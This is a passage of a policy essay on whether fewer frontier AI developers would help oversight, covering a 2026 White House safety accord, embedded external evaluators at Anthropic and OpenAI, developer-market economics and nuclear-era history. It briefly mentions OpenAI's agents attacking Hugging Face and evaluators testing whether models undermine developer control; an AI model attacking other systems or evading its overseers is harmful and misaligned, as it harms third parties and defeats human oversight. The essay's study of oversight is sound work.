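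*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) compared types of equipment that the mergers affected to different degrees. Where concentration rose more, the Pentagon awarded more money without competition or after only one bid. It also moved from fixed-price contracts towards contracts that cover the supplier's costs plus a fee, which give the supplier less reason to keep costs down. But Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in the cost of large weapon systems. They think the Pentagon kept prices down because it was often the only buyer.

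Governments have much less of this buying power over AI developers, which sell mainly to businesses and the public, so the result is more reassuring about a national project that sells only to the state than about a private monopoly with a billion users. The result is also about prices, and a contractor can charge a fair price and still hide a dangerous fault.

Evidence from banking suggests that the choice of overseer can matter even when the number of firms stays the same. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two groups of supervisors treated the same banks under the same rules. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. The study attributed the state supervisors'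 leniency partly to concern for the local economy and found no support for the idea that they hoped for jobs at the banks. An AI regulator could be lenient for a similar reason if its government thought a single developer was essential to growth or defence.

### What the White House accord requires

In autumn 2026 the US government left much of the job of overseeing AI developers to the developers. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

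1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, although it leaves open turning the four steps into law later. Trump called it "morally binding", suggested that about ten people would watch over the effort and promised to appoint someone to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

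Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It was to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Consulting these groups is much easier than inspecting a training run. The task force's leaders may have conflicting duties, since the intelligence agencies use frontier models themselves. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

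Under the accord's terms, the company's staff, outside auditor and directors check its compliance. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the boards would review the auditors' reports independently. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and can replace directors who press too hard.

### Outsiders inside Anthropic

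The most substantial part of this system is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Outside testers used to test models mainly after they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

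Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic can't veto their published analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

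Those terms improved on an older agreement that gave Anthropic a veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under that older agreement. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report.

METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. Its best estimate was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised the team.

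METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions but lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR was still able to tell readers about the redactions and which conclusions they affected. It was also able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

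Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers move faster, so competition made the company less open. A sole developer would have no domestic rivals and could in principle publish more, but it might still withhold the same details to keep them from China. A government project could also classify them.

Competition also helped create the arrangement at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman promised employee-like access after Anthropic had done so. Critics could then compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's. If OpenAI had been the only developer, they could have compared its terms only with Altman's promise.

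### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce agreed to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's.

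| Evaluator | Access | What the developer can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Any non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

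The restriction on internal-only models is serious, because a developer could misuse a model for months before releasing it. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see them, but the public and rival developers will not. The evaluators have some protection. Apollo says OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce may explain how the limits affected their conclusions.

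Apollo soon used that freedom. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that this mischaracterised the access OpenAI had initially meant to give, and that talks were continuing, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. The dispute suggests that an evaluator can embarrass a developer but can't force it to grant access.

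### Self-regulation and the companies' reply

Critics see all this as the industry regulating itself. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people and close social ties to AI company staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts that METR's staff would meet the legal standards of independence for financial auditors. Assessors at OpenAI can't access the internal messaging system or talk freely to staff the company hasn't approved. Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that such conversations help outsiders find what they have missed.

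The companies have a partial answer. Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some details would help malicious users or competitors, so trusted outsiders should examine those details on the public's behalf. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. It also said it expects to deepen these relationships. According to Faisal, OpenAI also argues that the US government lacks the skills to evaluate frontier models. That may be true today, but a government can hire evaluators, including people from METR and Apollo, and give them legal powers.

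Who chooses an auditor can matter a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

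METR and Transluce take no payment for this work, which removes one of the pressures that existed in Gujarat, but they still need the developer's permission to continue. That pressure would be worse with fewer developers. An evaluator that lost access to one of four developers could still study the other three, but if there were only one developer, it would have no frontier models left to examine.

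Legal powers do not guarantee effective oversight either. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. METR's study at Anthropic had the equivalent of two and a half people, while one of JPMorgan Chase's federal regulators had about 65 examiners on site in 2012. The bank still lost about $6 billion that year on the "London Whale" trades. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information and that the regulator had missed warning signs.

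### When fewer developers would help

Consolidation would help oversight most if skilled inspectors were scarce, had the legal right to stop a training run and could judge a model against a fixed standard. Inspectors can establish whether a model can break out of a sealed computer without examining another company's model, but they need comparisons to judge how much testing is reasonable or whether a disappointing safety record was avoidable. They would lose little of that ability to compare if six developers became three, provided the remaining three were independent of one another and didn't coordinate what they disclosed.

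The cost of inspectors would be a poor reason to merge developers. Giving each of six developers 60 inspectors would take 360 people. Assuming a generous $500,000 each, they would cost $180 million a year, less than 2% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Finding 360 qualified people would be harder than paying them, particularly while the developers are competing to hire them.

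Going from two developers to one would do the most harm where oversight is voluntary, as it was in the United States in late 2026. Evaluators would no longer have a second developer to use for comparison or to ask for access. A national regulator could still compare a sole domestic developer with foreign ones, but only if the foreign developers let it see comparable records.

A government can enforce inspections more easily if it gives inspectors legal powers before it merges its developers. While it has several, it can shut out any developer that refuses to admit inspectors and still rely on the others. After a merger, it will have to impose those powers on its only supplier.

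## How the market could reduce the number of developers

Rising costs could reduce the number of frontier developers before a government has to decide whether to merge them. If several developers ran out of money and a rival bought their remaining assets, the result would be much like a merger required by law, except that no legislature would have debated it or set conditions.

### Why size is an advantage

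Training a model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion. A $2 billion training run costs $200 per customer for a developer with 10 million customers, but $2 per customer for one with a billion. A developer with more customers can therefore charge less or put more money into its next model.

A developer's next model will usually cost more than its last. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, so a company that could barely match it one year would need about four times as much money the next. Chips and experienced researchers are also scarce. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which few start-ups could match.

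Companies with other profitable businesses can wait longer for their AI to make money. The AI Now Institute argues that this favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell computing power to other developers.

Owning data centres can help too. Gryc (2026) points out in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling* that a developer that leases its computing power pays more as its customers use more. If it pays $60 in rent for every $100 of sales, it keeps $80 million on sales of $200 million. A developer that owns a data centre costing $60 million a year would keep $140 million on the same sales, ignoring electricity, but it would lose money if sales fell below $60 million.

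Gryc predicted in July 2026 that Anthropic would struggle to stay ahead because it owned no data centres and its best model cost nearly three times as much per completed task as its competitors' models. By November, Anthropic had completed a record stock market debut and still shared the lead. A developer that leases its data centres can evidently survive as long as customers will pay extra for the best model.

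### How many developers customers can pay for

Economies of scale favour fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought point out that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, a second project has a reason to enter.

The same reasoning works for any number. Let *R* be the industry's yearly revenue after the cost of serving customers, and *C* the yearly cost of keeping one developer at the frontier. If *n* equal developers share the revenue, each can cover its costs as long as:

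R/n ≥ C, or n ≤ R/C

With *R* = 300 and *C* = 100, there is room for three. If a fourth entered, each would earn 75 and lose 25.

Three developers building similar models would spend three times as much as one developer building a single model. Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project might be more efficient in this sense, but markets don't always reach the most efficient arrangement. Competition might also produce enough innovation to justify the extra spending.

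The simple ratio probably overstates the number, because it assumes that total revenue stays the same when another developer enters. Rivals usually push prices down. In the Cournot model, a standard textbook account of competition, identical firms each decide how much to sell, and the price falls steadily as total sales rise. If a monopolist would earn *M* after the cost of serving customers, each of *n* firms earns 4*M*/(*n* + 1)². With *M* = 300 and *C* = 100, there is room for only two:

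| Developers | Total earnings | Earnings of each | Profit or loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | +200 |
| 2 | 267 | 133 | +33 |
| 3 | 225 | 75 | −25 |

In this model, a second developer can survive once *M* reaches 2.25 times *C*, which is close to Hadshar and Davidson's figure of double. A third can survive at four times *C*, and a fourth at 6.25 times. Competition can also be fiercer than the model assumes. If customers saw no difference between two developers' AI systems and always bought the cheaper one, the price could fall to the cost of serving customers, and neither developer would recover its training costs.

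Unequal market shares also reduce the number of developers the market can support. If three developers split revenue of 300 into shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, they earn 180, 90 and 30, and only the largest covers its costs. If the smallest then leaves and the other two gain its customers in proportion to their size, they earn 200 and 100, so the smaller one just breaks even.

The number of developers the market can support can also change from one generation of models to the next. If revenue doubles and costs triple with each generation, *R*/*C* falls from 300/100 = 3 to 600/300 = 2, and then to 1,200/900 ≈ 1.3. The market can then support only one developer, even though it is four times as large. If revenue tripled and costs doubled instead, the ratio would rise from 3 to 4.5 after one generation.

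Growing revenue may itself raise developers' costs. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when companies can win customers by spending more on quality, a bigger market may lead to more spending instead of more companies. AI seems to fit this description well, since developers have spent much of their new revenue on computing power.

Nobody can yet put reliable numbers into the formula. OpenAI and Anthropic both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, so on that quarter's figures alone, the market could not support either company at its current spending. Investors covered the losses because they expected revenue to grow, and either company could also cut its costs by choosing to stay some months behind the leader.

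### Four ways to lose a developer

A frontier developer can disappear through a merger, a hiring deal, bankruptcy or a decision to stop competing at the frontier. Who ends up with its staff and models depends on which of these happens.

Unlike a merger, which puts both companies entirely under one owner, a hiring deal leaves the developer in existence as a company, while a larger company hires its leaders and many of its researchers and pays to license its technology. In March 2024 the American start-up Inflection announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Later that month Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. Inflection stayed in business but was no longer a serious competitor at the frontier.

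Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google made one with Character.AI in August. Adept had said that continuing to build its own general models would require raising a lot of money. Character.AI soon stopped training large models and concentrated on its chatbot product. Google made the deal partly to rehire Noam Shazeer, who had co-founded Character.AI after leaving Google. He left Google again two years later to join OpenAI.

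Bankruptcy would not necessarily reduce the number of developers, because American law lets a company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. If a developer closed, it might have few physical assets to sell, since it probably rented its computers. Its researchers could join several different rivals, which would spread its knowledge more widely than a merger would. But its creditors might sell its model weights to the highest bidder, which could be the market leader.

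Leaving the frontier is the hardest exit to recognise, because a developer may release weaker models each year as its managers decide that the best ones cost too much. It may also recover, as Google did in October 2026.

### SpaceX, xAI and Tesla

Some very large mergers leave the number of frontier developers unchanged. SpaceX, which had not been training frontier models of its own, absorbed xAI before going public in June 2026. The merger gave xAI a richer owner and put Grok under the same management as the data centres that SpaceX rents to xAI's rivals.

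In October Elon Musk proposed combining SpaceX with Tesla, the electric car company he also runs. Musk argued that the two could then work more closely on chip design, robotics and software (Rao and Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*). A former Justice Department official said that the legal risks were real, but that regulators tend to see "vertical" mergers, which join companies at different stages of a supply chain, as good for competition (Gold, 2026, *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*).

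On 7 December, Tesla and SpaceX announced that they had ended their merger talks because special committees of their boards could not agree on a valuation and other important terms, as Betz (2026) reports in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement*. Tesla has dissolved its committee, according to TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026).

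The merger would have mattered more for Musk's power than for the number of developers. In November Parekh put Musk's share of the votes at 84% in SpaceX and 20% in Tesla, and estimated that it could be about 74% in a combined company. Tesla's other shareholders can now outvote Musk, but the merger would have ended that and left one person in firm control of a frontier developer, a rocket company and a maker of cars and robots. A regulator that considered only competition between AI models might have found little reason to object.

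### How a bust could help the largest companies

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks consolidation could come suddenly. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Fortune (2026) counts three booms and busts in American railway construction between 1869 and 1896. At the peak of the most dramatic boom, in the early 1870s, companies spent $400 million a year, nearly 5% of the country's GDP. After the panic of 1893, about a quarter of the country's railway mileage went into bankruptcy, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of the failed lines into larger systems.

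An AI bust could remove developers that would have been profitable later. Suppose four developers each earn $60 for every $100 they spend, and investors cover the gap because they expect sales to double. If the investors lose confidence, a parent company that makes money from advertising or cloud services can cover its developer's losses. The other developers must cut their research, find a buyer or close. Google is in a stronger position than OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend much more on outside money.

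The largest companies might not gain so much. A crash would make chips, data centres and researchers cheaper, which would help newcomers as well as survivors. It would also leave cloud companies such as Microsoft with less money to buy rivals, because AI developers are among their largest customers.

AI chips go out of date within a few years, unlike railway tracks, which stayed useful after the companies that laid them had failed. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could remain useful after an AI bust, but only with supportive regulation. Even then, few companies could afford to train better models.

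### Gahntz's four scenarios

Wheeler warns of one possible future. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four, which depend on how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital a developer needs to build a competitive one. The last column of the table adds an inference about the number of frontier developers.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Likely effect on the number |
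|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Many developers near the frontier |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few very large ones with thin margins |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Many overall, but perhaps one or two in each field |
| Big AI | No | High | A few, with high profits |

According to Gahntz, only Big AI would justify the current valuations of the frontier developers. So investors who buy shares at these prices are betting on a future with few serious competitors. But high profits also attract entrants, so Big AI might support more developers than Brent Crude AI. In Brent Crude AI, interchangeable models and high costs could cause a price war that leaves room for only one or two developers.

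Specialized Frontiers could be falsely reassuring. There might be 20 successful developers, but if only one could build the best models for hacking or weapons design, its rivals in medicine or law would do little to restrain it.

Gahntz also finds that companies that supply chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios. Even in Generic AI, the scenario with the most developers, many of them could depend on the same few cloud companies. Gahntz therefore recommends measures that would help in most of the scenarios, such as making it cheaper to switch cloud providers and attaching conditions to public spending on AI.

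### What could keep the number up

Merger control is the most direct obstacle to consolidation. American agencies' 2023 merger guidelines use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but with shares as percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800. Based on shares of computing power, the index for the five largest American developers was already about 2,220 at the end of 2025. A merger of Meta's and SpaceXAI's AI businesses would have added about 330 points, and one between OpenAI and Anthropic about 1,100. Regulators usually measure shares of sales instead, but either merger would probably face a serious challenge.

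The rules do less to prevent the other ways of losing a developer. A regulator cannot make a company keep training frontier models. Hiring deals can also fall outside merger law, although Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor.

A bust would make merger control harder to apply. American law can allow an otherwise illegal merger if the target is about to fail, cannot reorganise and has found no buyer that would do less harm to competition. If investors had just abandoned every small developer, a dominant company might be the only bidder. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* (2026) that enforcement after the fact is already too slow for technology markets.

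Cheap imitation helps followers but could reduce the number of developers at the frontier. *The Commanding Heights* (Manidis and Roberts, 2026) claims that new frontier models become commodities within months. This makes it cheaper to follow the leaders, especially when some followers publish their weights, but it also takes revenue from the companies that pay for the most advanced training. If imitators took a third of the 300 in the earlier example, the remaining 200 would support two frontier developers instead of three. A wider count that included companies a year behind might still rise.

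New developers still appear. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. Both companies were within a year of the lead in August 2026. But these founders could raise unusually large sums. More entry now also does not guarantee more competitors later. Brookings, drawing lessons for AI, explains that the US Telecommunications Act of 1996 encouraged phone and cable companies to enter one another's markets. The seven regional phone companies of that time still merged into three.

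### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A developer could also leave the race to make it safer. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

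This promise may no longer mean much. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new principles in April without repeating the promise. Altman expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the new principles did not cancel the promise, and the charter on OpenAI's website still contained it on 24 June.

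OpenAI has since spoken more favourably of competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, it credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. Parekh notes that Altman had argued against a single superintelligence in an interview a month earlier.

Even if OpenAI still intends to keep the promise, the wording leaves it much discretion. OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values, how close that rival was to AGI and whether it was ahead. While the leading models are almost level, OpenAI could reasonably say that no rival is about to reach AGI first. The charter also leaves the form of assistance to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI could lend a rival some safety researchers, which would leave two independent developers, or hand over its computing power, which would leave one.

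## What happened when nuclear technology was placed under one authority

A government can also create a single developer by law. The United States did this with nuclear technology in the 1940s, and then proposed a single authority for the whole world. The three decades after the war are just as useful to study as the wartime race to build the bomb, because by then Congress was trying to correct the monopoly's faults. People who now call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI are usually thinking of the race.

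### Who ran the Manhattan Project

Five people made broad policy for the bomb project under President Roosevelt. They were Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government published days after Hiroshima. Although this small group controlled the project, separate teams below it pursued different ways of making bomb fuel.

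General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge in 1942, gained far more power than the job first carried. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the early nuclear years for lessons about AI, describes how Groves began by building factories, went on to control research, weapon design, security and intelligence, and finally helped plan the bombings. He told each group only what it needed for its own work, which protected secrets but also let him win arguments by pointing out that his opponents did not know the facts.

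The Manhattan Project's huge workforce could do little to restrain its leaders, because most of the workers did not know they were building a bomb.

### What Congress knew

Congress paid for the bomb mostly without knowing it. At first, officials took the money from other budgets, such as that of the Army Corps of Engineers. In 1944 they needed more, so they briefed seven or eight members of Congress, who secured $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson says she searched the floor debates and found that nobody had questioned the item.

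Members of Congress who did ask questions learned little. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), by Stimson's deputy, Patterson, records that the War Department had refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the project's site in Washington state. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee that funded the army, threatened to demand an investigation. By then the department had spent $1.2 billion on the project. Patterson recommended showing Engel rough figures for land, housing and roads, hoping they would satisfy him "for the time being".

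Truman learned what the site was for only in April 1945, when he became president after Roosevelt's death. Engel eventually saw the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but only with presidential approval.

The Manhattan Project had good reasons for secrecy during the war, since Germany might also have been building a bomb. But it hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union, which was receiving information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the project's British team.

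### Racing a rival that had barely started

The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, but its scientists still raced because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. According to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), this fear lasted until an Allied intelligence mission investigated in 1944. In fact, German scientists made little progress toward a weapon during the war.

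The project's leaders had a comfortable lead for years before they knew it, and the project did not slow down when they found out. The United States was still fighting Japan, which gave it a new use for the bomb and another reason to continue. Even so, this is evidence against the hope that a national project would relax once it was comfortably ahead.

### How Britain lost its place

Britain was the first country to start a serious bomb programme, but it lacked the resources to build the plants while fighting for survival. It reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent its scientists to join the American project. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) committed the two countries to pool their knowledge, avoid duplicating large plants, and never use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.

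A year later, Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, went further. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they agreed that full collaboration on nuclear work, code-named "tube alloys", should continue after Japan's defeat until both countries decided to end it. They kept it secret from most American officials, including Truman, who ignored it after finding out.

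The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* then made most collaboration with other countries illegal. It barred the United States from exchanging information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on secret nuclear data to give a foreign nation an advantage could go to prison for 20 years, even if that nation was an ally.

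Only treaties that the Senate had approved or international agreements that Congress approved later could override the Act. Roosevelt's promises to Churchill were neither. Few members of Congress could have defended them anyway, because the British government did not publish the Quebec Agreement until 1954.

The December 1945 bill would have let scientists share basic information freely, according to an account by the Y-12 National Security Complex, a nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge. Congress dropped that section as suspicion of the Soviet Union grew. News reports of a Soviet spy ring had alarmed the public in February 1946.

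Britain restarted its programme after Hiroshima. Congress began to relax the rules in 1951 with *Public Law 235*, which allowed limited sharing. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, so the attempt to keep the technology in one country left the allies with two separate projects. A country that gives up its own developer to join a partner's would be wise to get the terms approved by the partner's legislature as well as its president. It would be safer still if it kept some of the equipment and experts at home.

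### The Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly

The first bill for controlling nuclear energy after the war would have given the armed forces a large role. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that many of the scientists who had built the bomb became political activists to oppose the bill. Congress instead gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members needed the Senate's approval.

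The Commission had an almost complete monopoly. The 1946 Act made it the owner of every plant in the country that could produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also owned all fissionable material, the forms of uranium and plutonium that can release energy in a chain reaction. Congress cancelled patents on inventions useful only for making weapons and compensated the inventors.

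Under Truman, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept almost all the country's bombs because officials feared that the armed forces might use them too soon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Commission also made the bombs, but it could not use them. Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, began transferring the bombs to the armed forces, although only the president could authorise their use.

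To avoid a repeat of its wartime ignorance, Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, which the Commission had to keep fully informed. The committee's members had much better access to information than Engel had had, but they often used it to press for more weapons and reactors. Most other members of Congress still knew very little.

Secrecy also misled the government itself. In January 1946, military planners drew up plans for an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 bombs, including reserves. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at about seven bombs at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs there were. A single authority can keep information from its own side so effectively that nobody can correct its mistakes.

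### A second laboratory to compete with the first

By the early 1950s some scientists and politicians thought the monopoly had become complacent. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, was the only laboratory that designed nuclear explosives. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a second, partly to develop the hydrogen bomb faster. The Commission resisted, so Teller took his case to the Joint Committee and the Defense Department. Both supported him, and the Commission gave in. The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952.

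The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains part of the reasoning. Scientists do better work when equally skilled colleagues challenge them, so Livermore deliberately worked on different designs from those at Los Alamos. *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis's thesis on the two laboratories, describes an informal rule against duplicating work and strong congressional support for competition.

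Los Alamos National Laboratory admits that its scientists were gleeful when the first two tests by its rival, Livermore, failed. Livermore later became known for hydrogen bombs that were small but very powerful. Keeping two laboratories cost more than one, but it broadened the range of designs and gave the government a second group of experts who could judge them.

The rivalry between the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories is the best evidence in the nuclear record that a single authority can keep some of the benefits of competition. But Livermore did not serve as a check on the Atomic Energy Commission. Both laboratories depended on the Commission for money, and the same secrecy laws would have stopped either from telling the public about an abuse. Competition also gave each laboratory a reason to propose new weapons. An AI project with two internal teams would probably produce better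 research and more reliable reviews, but it would still need someone outside who was free to expose abuses by its leaders.

### Opening the industry and splitting the Commission

The monopoly also discouraged civilian nuclear power, since companies could not own reactors. Other countries were developing nuclear power too, and American politicians worried about falling behind. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence, but the government still owned all "special nuclear material", the kind that could fuel a bomb.

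Companies were slow to enter the new market, partly because one accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress limited their liability and promised public money for some of the damage. Opening the industry had added private companies, but they still depended on the state for fuel, licences and protection from lawsuits.

It also gave the Commission the conflicting jobs of promoting nuclear power and deciding whether each reactor was safe enough to build. Critics came to think the Commission cared more about promotion. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that its procedures for protecting the environment did not comply with the law.

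Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors, and a separate agency took over research and weapons. Congress did not want the same officials both promoting an industry and judging its safety. Correcting this conflict of interest had taken 20 years, even though it was fairly obvious from the start and the country had elections, courts and a free press. A single AI project would probably have the same conflict if it wrote or enforced its own safety rules, and with powerful AI there might not be 20 years to fix it.

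### The plan for one international authority

In January 1946 the U.S. State Department asked a group of consultants to work out how the world could control nuclear energy. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and in about two months they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It is named after Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants and later became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of it.

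The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. If countries could run their own uranium plants for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to work out whether each plant was secretly making bomb fuel. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's dangerous facilities. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

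The authority would also do weapons research, so that its staff could recognise new dangers. It would spread its plants among several countries, so no single country would get them all if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

Under the plan, countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" by adding another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon criticised denaturing as impractical, and it never worked as the consultants had hoped. Much of the plan depended on a clear distinction between safe and dangerous uses, which did not exist.

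### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it considerably. He presented the new version in June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
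|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Mostly private companies run them | No international owner |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at the end of a gradual process | The United States gives them up once controls are working | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |
| Early steps | Countries share information in stages | The authority surveys raw materials, including the Soviet Union's | Countries ban the bomb |
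| Violations | Openness gives other countries warning | Swift punishment that no country can veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which let any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council block its decisions. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a Security Council vote would not settle that.

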